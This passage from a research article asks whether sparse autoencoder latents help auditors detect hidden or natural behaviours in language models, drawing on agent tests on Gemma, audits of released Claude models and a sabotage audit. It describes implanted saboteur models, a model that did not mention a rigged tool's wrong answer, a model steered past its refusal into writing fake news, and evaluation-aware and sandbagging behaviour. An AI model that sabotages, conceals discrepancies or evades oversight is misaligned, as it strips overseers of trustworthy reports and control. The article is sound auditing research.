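In the test, another agent reads the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. With the SAE, it can make up to five calls. In each call it chooses up to 32 tokens and sees the labels of the 15 strongest latents on each token, which gives at most 2,400 labels per claim. The score in the table is the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The results are for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

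| Agent | Conversation only | With SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

No agent did better with the SAE, and Gemini did significantly worse. The other two tools did not help either. Changing the number of calls or tokens made almost no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. The team found the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

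The agents did take the labels into account. Claude Opus 4.8 changed 13% of its yes-or-no answers on the 682 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Of these changes, 76% were to "no effect", so it made about 67 new mistakes and 21 corrections. On the 612 claims where the edit had no effect, it changed 8% of its answers, 71% of them to "no effect", for about 35 corrections and 14 new mistakes. Overall, the labels led to about 25 fewer correct answers. The agent seems to have concluded too readily that the edit had no effect when it saw no latents linking it to the behaviour.

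Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours are easier to spot because they add something that doesn't belong. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active on the assistant token but don't appear in the conversation. In a natural case like the random number function, the cause is already in the prompt. The latents can show that the model is processing a "max" parameter and a range of numbers, but an auditor can see both by reading the conversation, and the latents' labels don't show that one led to the other.

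The team chose these tools because they had worked in earlier auditing games. SAEs worked better in the 2025 game than in *AuditBench*, where they hardly helped, so the contrast between implanted and natural behaviours may be smaller than it looks.

The test also leaves out much of what a latent search can do. The agents could not steer the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. They saw the strongest latents on each token but had no ranking of latents against control text. An auditor who compared the 26 mistaken replies with the four correct ones might have found a latent that separates them. The result therefore applies to reading labels off a single conversation, which is the easiest way to use an SAE and probably a common one.

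### Audits of released models

Searching latents would matter most in audits of released models, but these audits are the hardest to evaluate because nobody knows what they should find. Anthropic used its investigator agent on Claude Opus 4 and reports that the agent found several notable behaviours. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* describes one case, in which the agent found a latent for misinformation and used it to steer the model into writing fake news articles that it would otherwise have refused to write. This shows that steering can bypass a refusal, but it is not evidence of a hidden objective, since a model needs some representation of misinformation to refuse to produce it.

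Later audits have used latents mostly to examine suspicions that auditors already had. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports activations of latents related to being tested, and the one for Claude Mythos 5 describes using interpretability tools to look for unspoken reasoning about graders and for negative emotions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such cases have no known right answer, and that the system cards present most of their examples with caveats.

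Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more detailed example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and had to use a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could have been a sign of deception. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had computed the answer while reading the problem and then relied on its own result.

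The auditors checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent contributed to an output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active as the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. The graph therefore supported the more innocent explanation of where the answer came from, but not of why the model didn't mention the discrepancy.

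Here the latents provided evidence about a mechanism, which the conversation alone could not, but they did not provide the idea. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. Both models put the right one first in all ten attempts. For three other behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped explain, the right cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An auditor can easily check whether a search contributed a new idea by asking a language model for hypotheses before looking at any latents.

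In a post accompanying their paper, Karvonen and colleagues note that most system cards don't separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript. They also urge caution about claims that, for example, a model considered it legitimate to get around a permission. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered this illegitimate, and activations alone are weak evidence for that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

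The saboteur audit of January 2026 did not use latents. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 test conversations with Petri, and a human auditor had two hours to classify the five models. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. Reading transcripts was enough because the saboteurs sometimes sabotaged openly and wrote about their goal.

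In this audit, as in *AuditBench*, finding evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. The automated summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the overall reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. They missed the evidence against the other two among thousands of conversations with milder problems. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Ranking latents by their average activation also risks missing serious evidence among milder problems.

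### What each kind of test can show

Researchers can say with confidence that an audit missed something only when the behaviour was implanted. But tests on implanted behaviours probably make latent searches look better than they are. Narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave traces that show up even on unrelated text, which is how labels about regulation could appear on prompts that had nothing to do with it. An objective that developed gradually over a long and varied training run may leave no such trace. The poor results for SAEs on *AuditBench* are therefore stronger evidence than the successes, because the conditions should have favoured SAEs. An SAE trained on the audited model's own data might still do better, since only Anthropic's agents in 2025 had one.

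The choice of agent also matters, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a more capable one might have understood what the programming labels implied. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing reliable from an SAE in the 2025 game, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing on natural behaviours, so a weak agent can't be the whole explanation. All three had the same kind of evidence. As far as the studies describe, they read labels written in advance for another purpose and could not rank latents against control text. In the sandbagging study, people who had that comparison found a better lead than those at the top of the ranking, though they already knew the answer.

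Human teams can do things these agents did not, such as read the underlying passages, doubt a label or notice that two odd latents belong together. But it is hard to get enough teams to test whether an SAE helps, and the 2025 game had four. Even if an SAE raised a team's chance of success from 50% to 75%, which would be a very large effect, researchers would need about 58 games with the SAE and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

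*AuditBench* makes such an experiment more realistic than it was in 2025. It covers 14 behaviours, so one person can audit 14 models without repeating a behaviour. If nine people each audited one model per behaviour, using an SAE on half of the models, they would complete 126 audits, roughly the number required.
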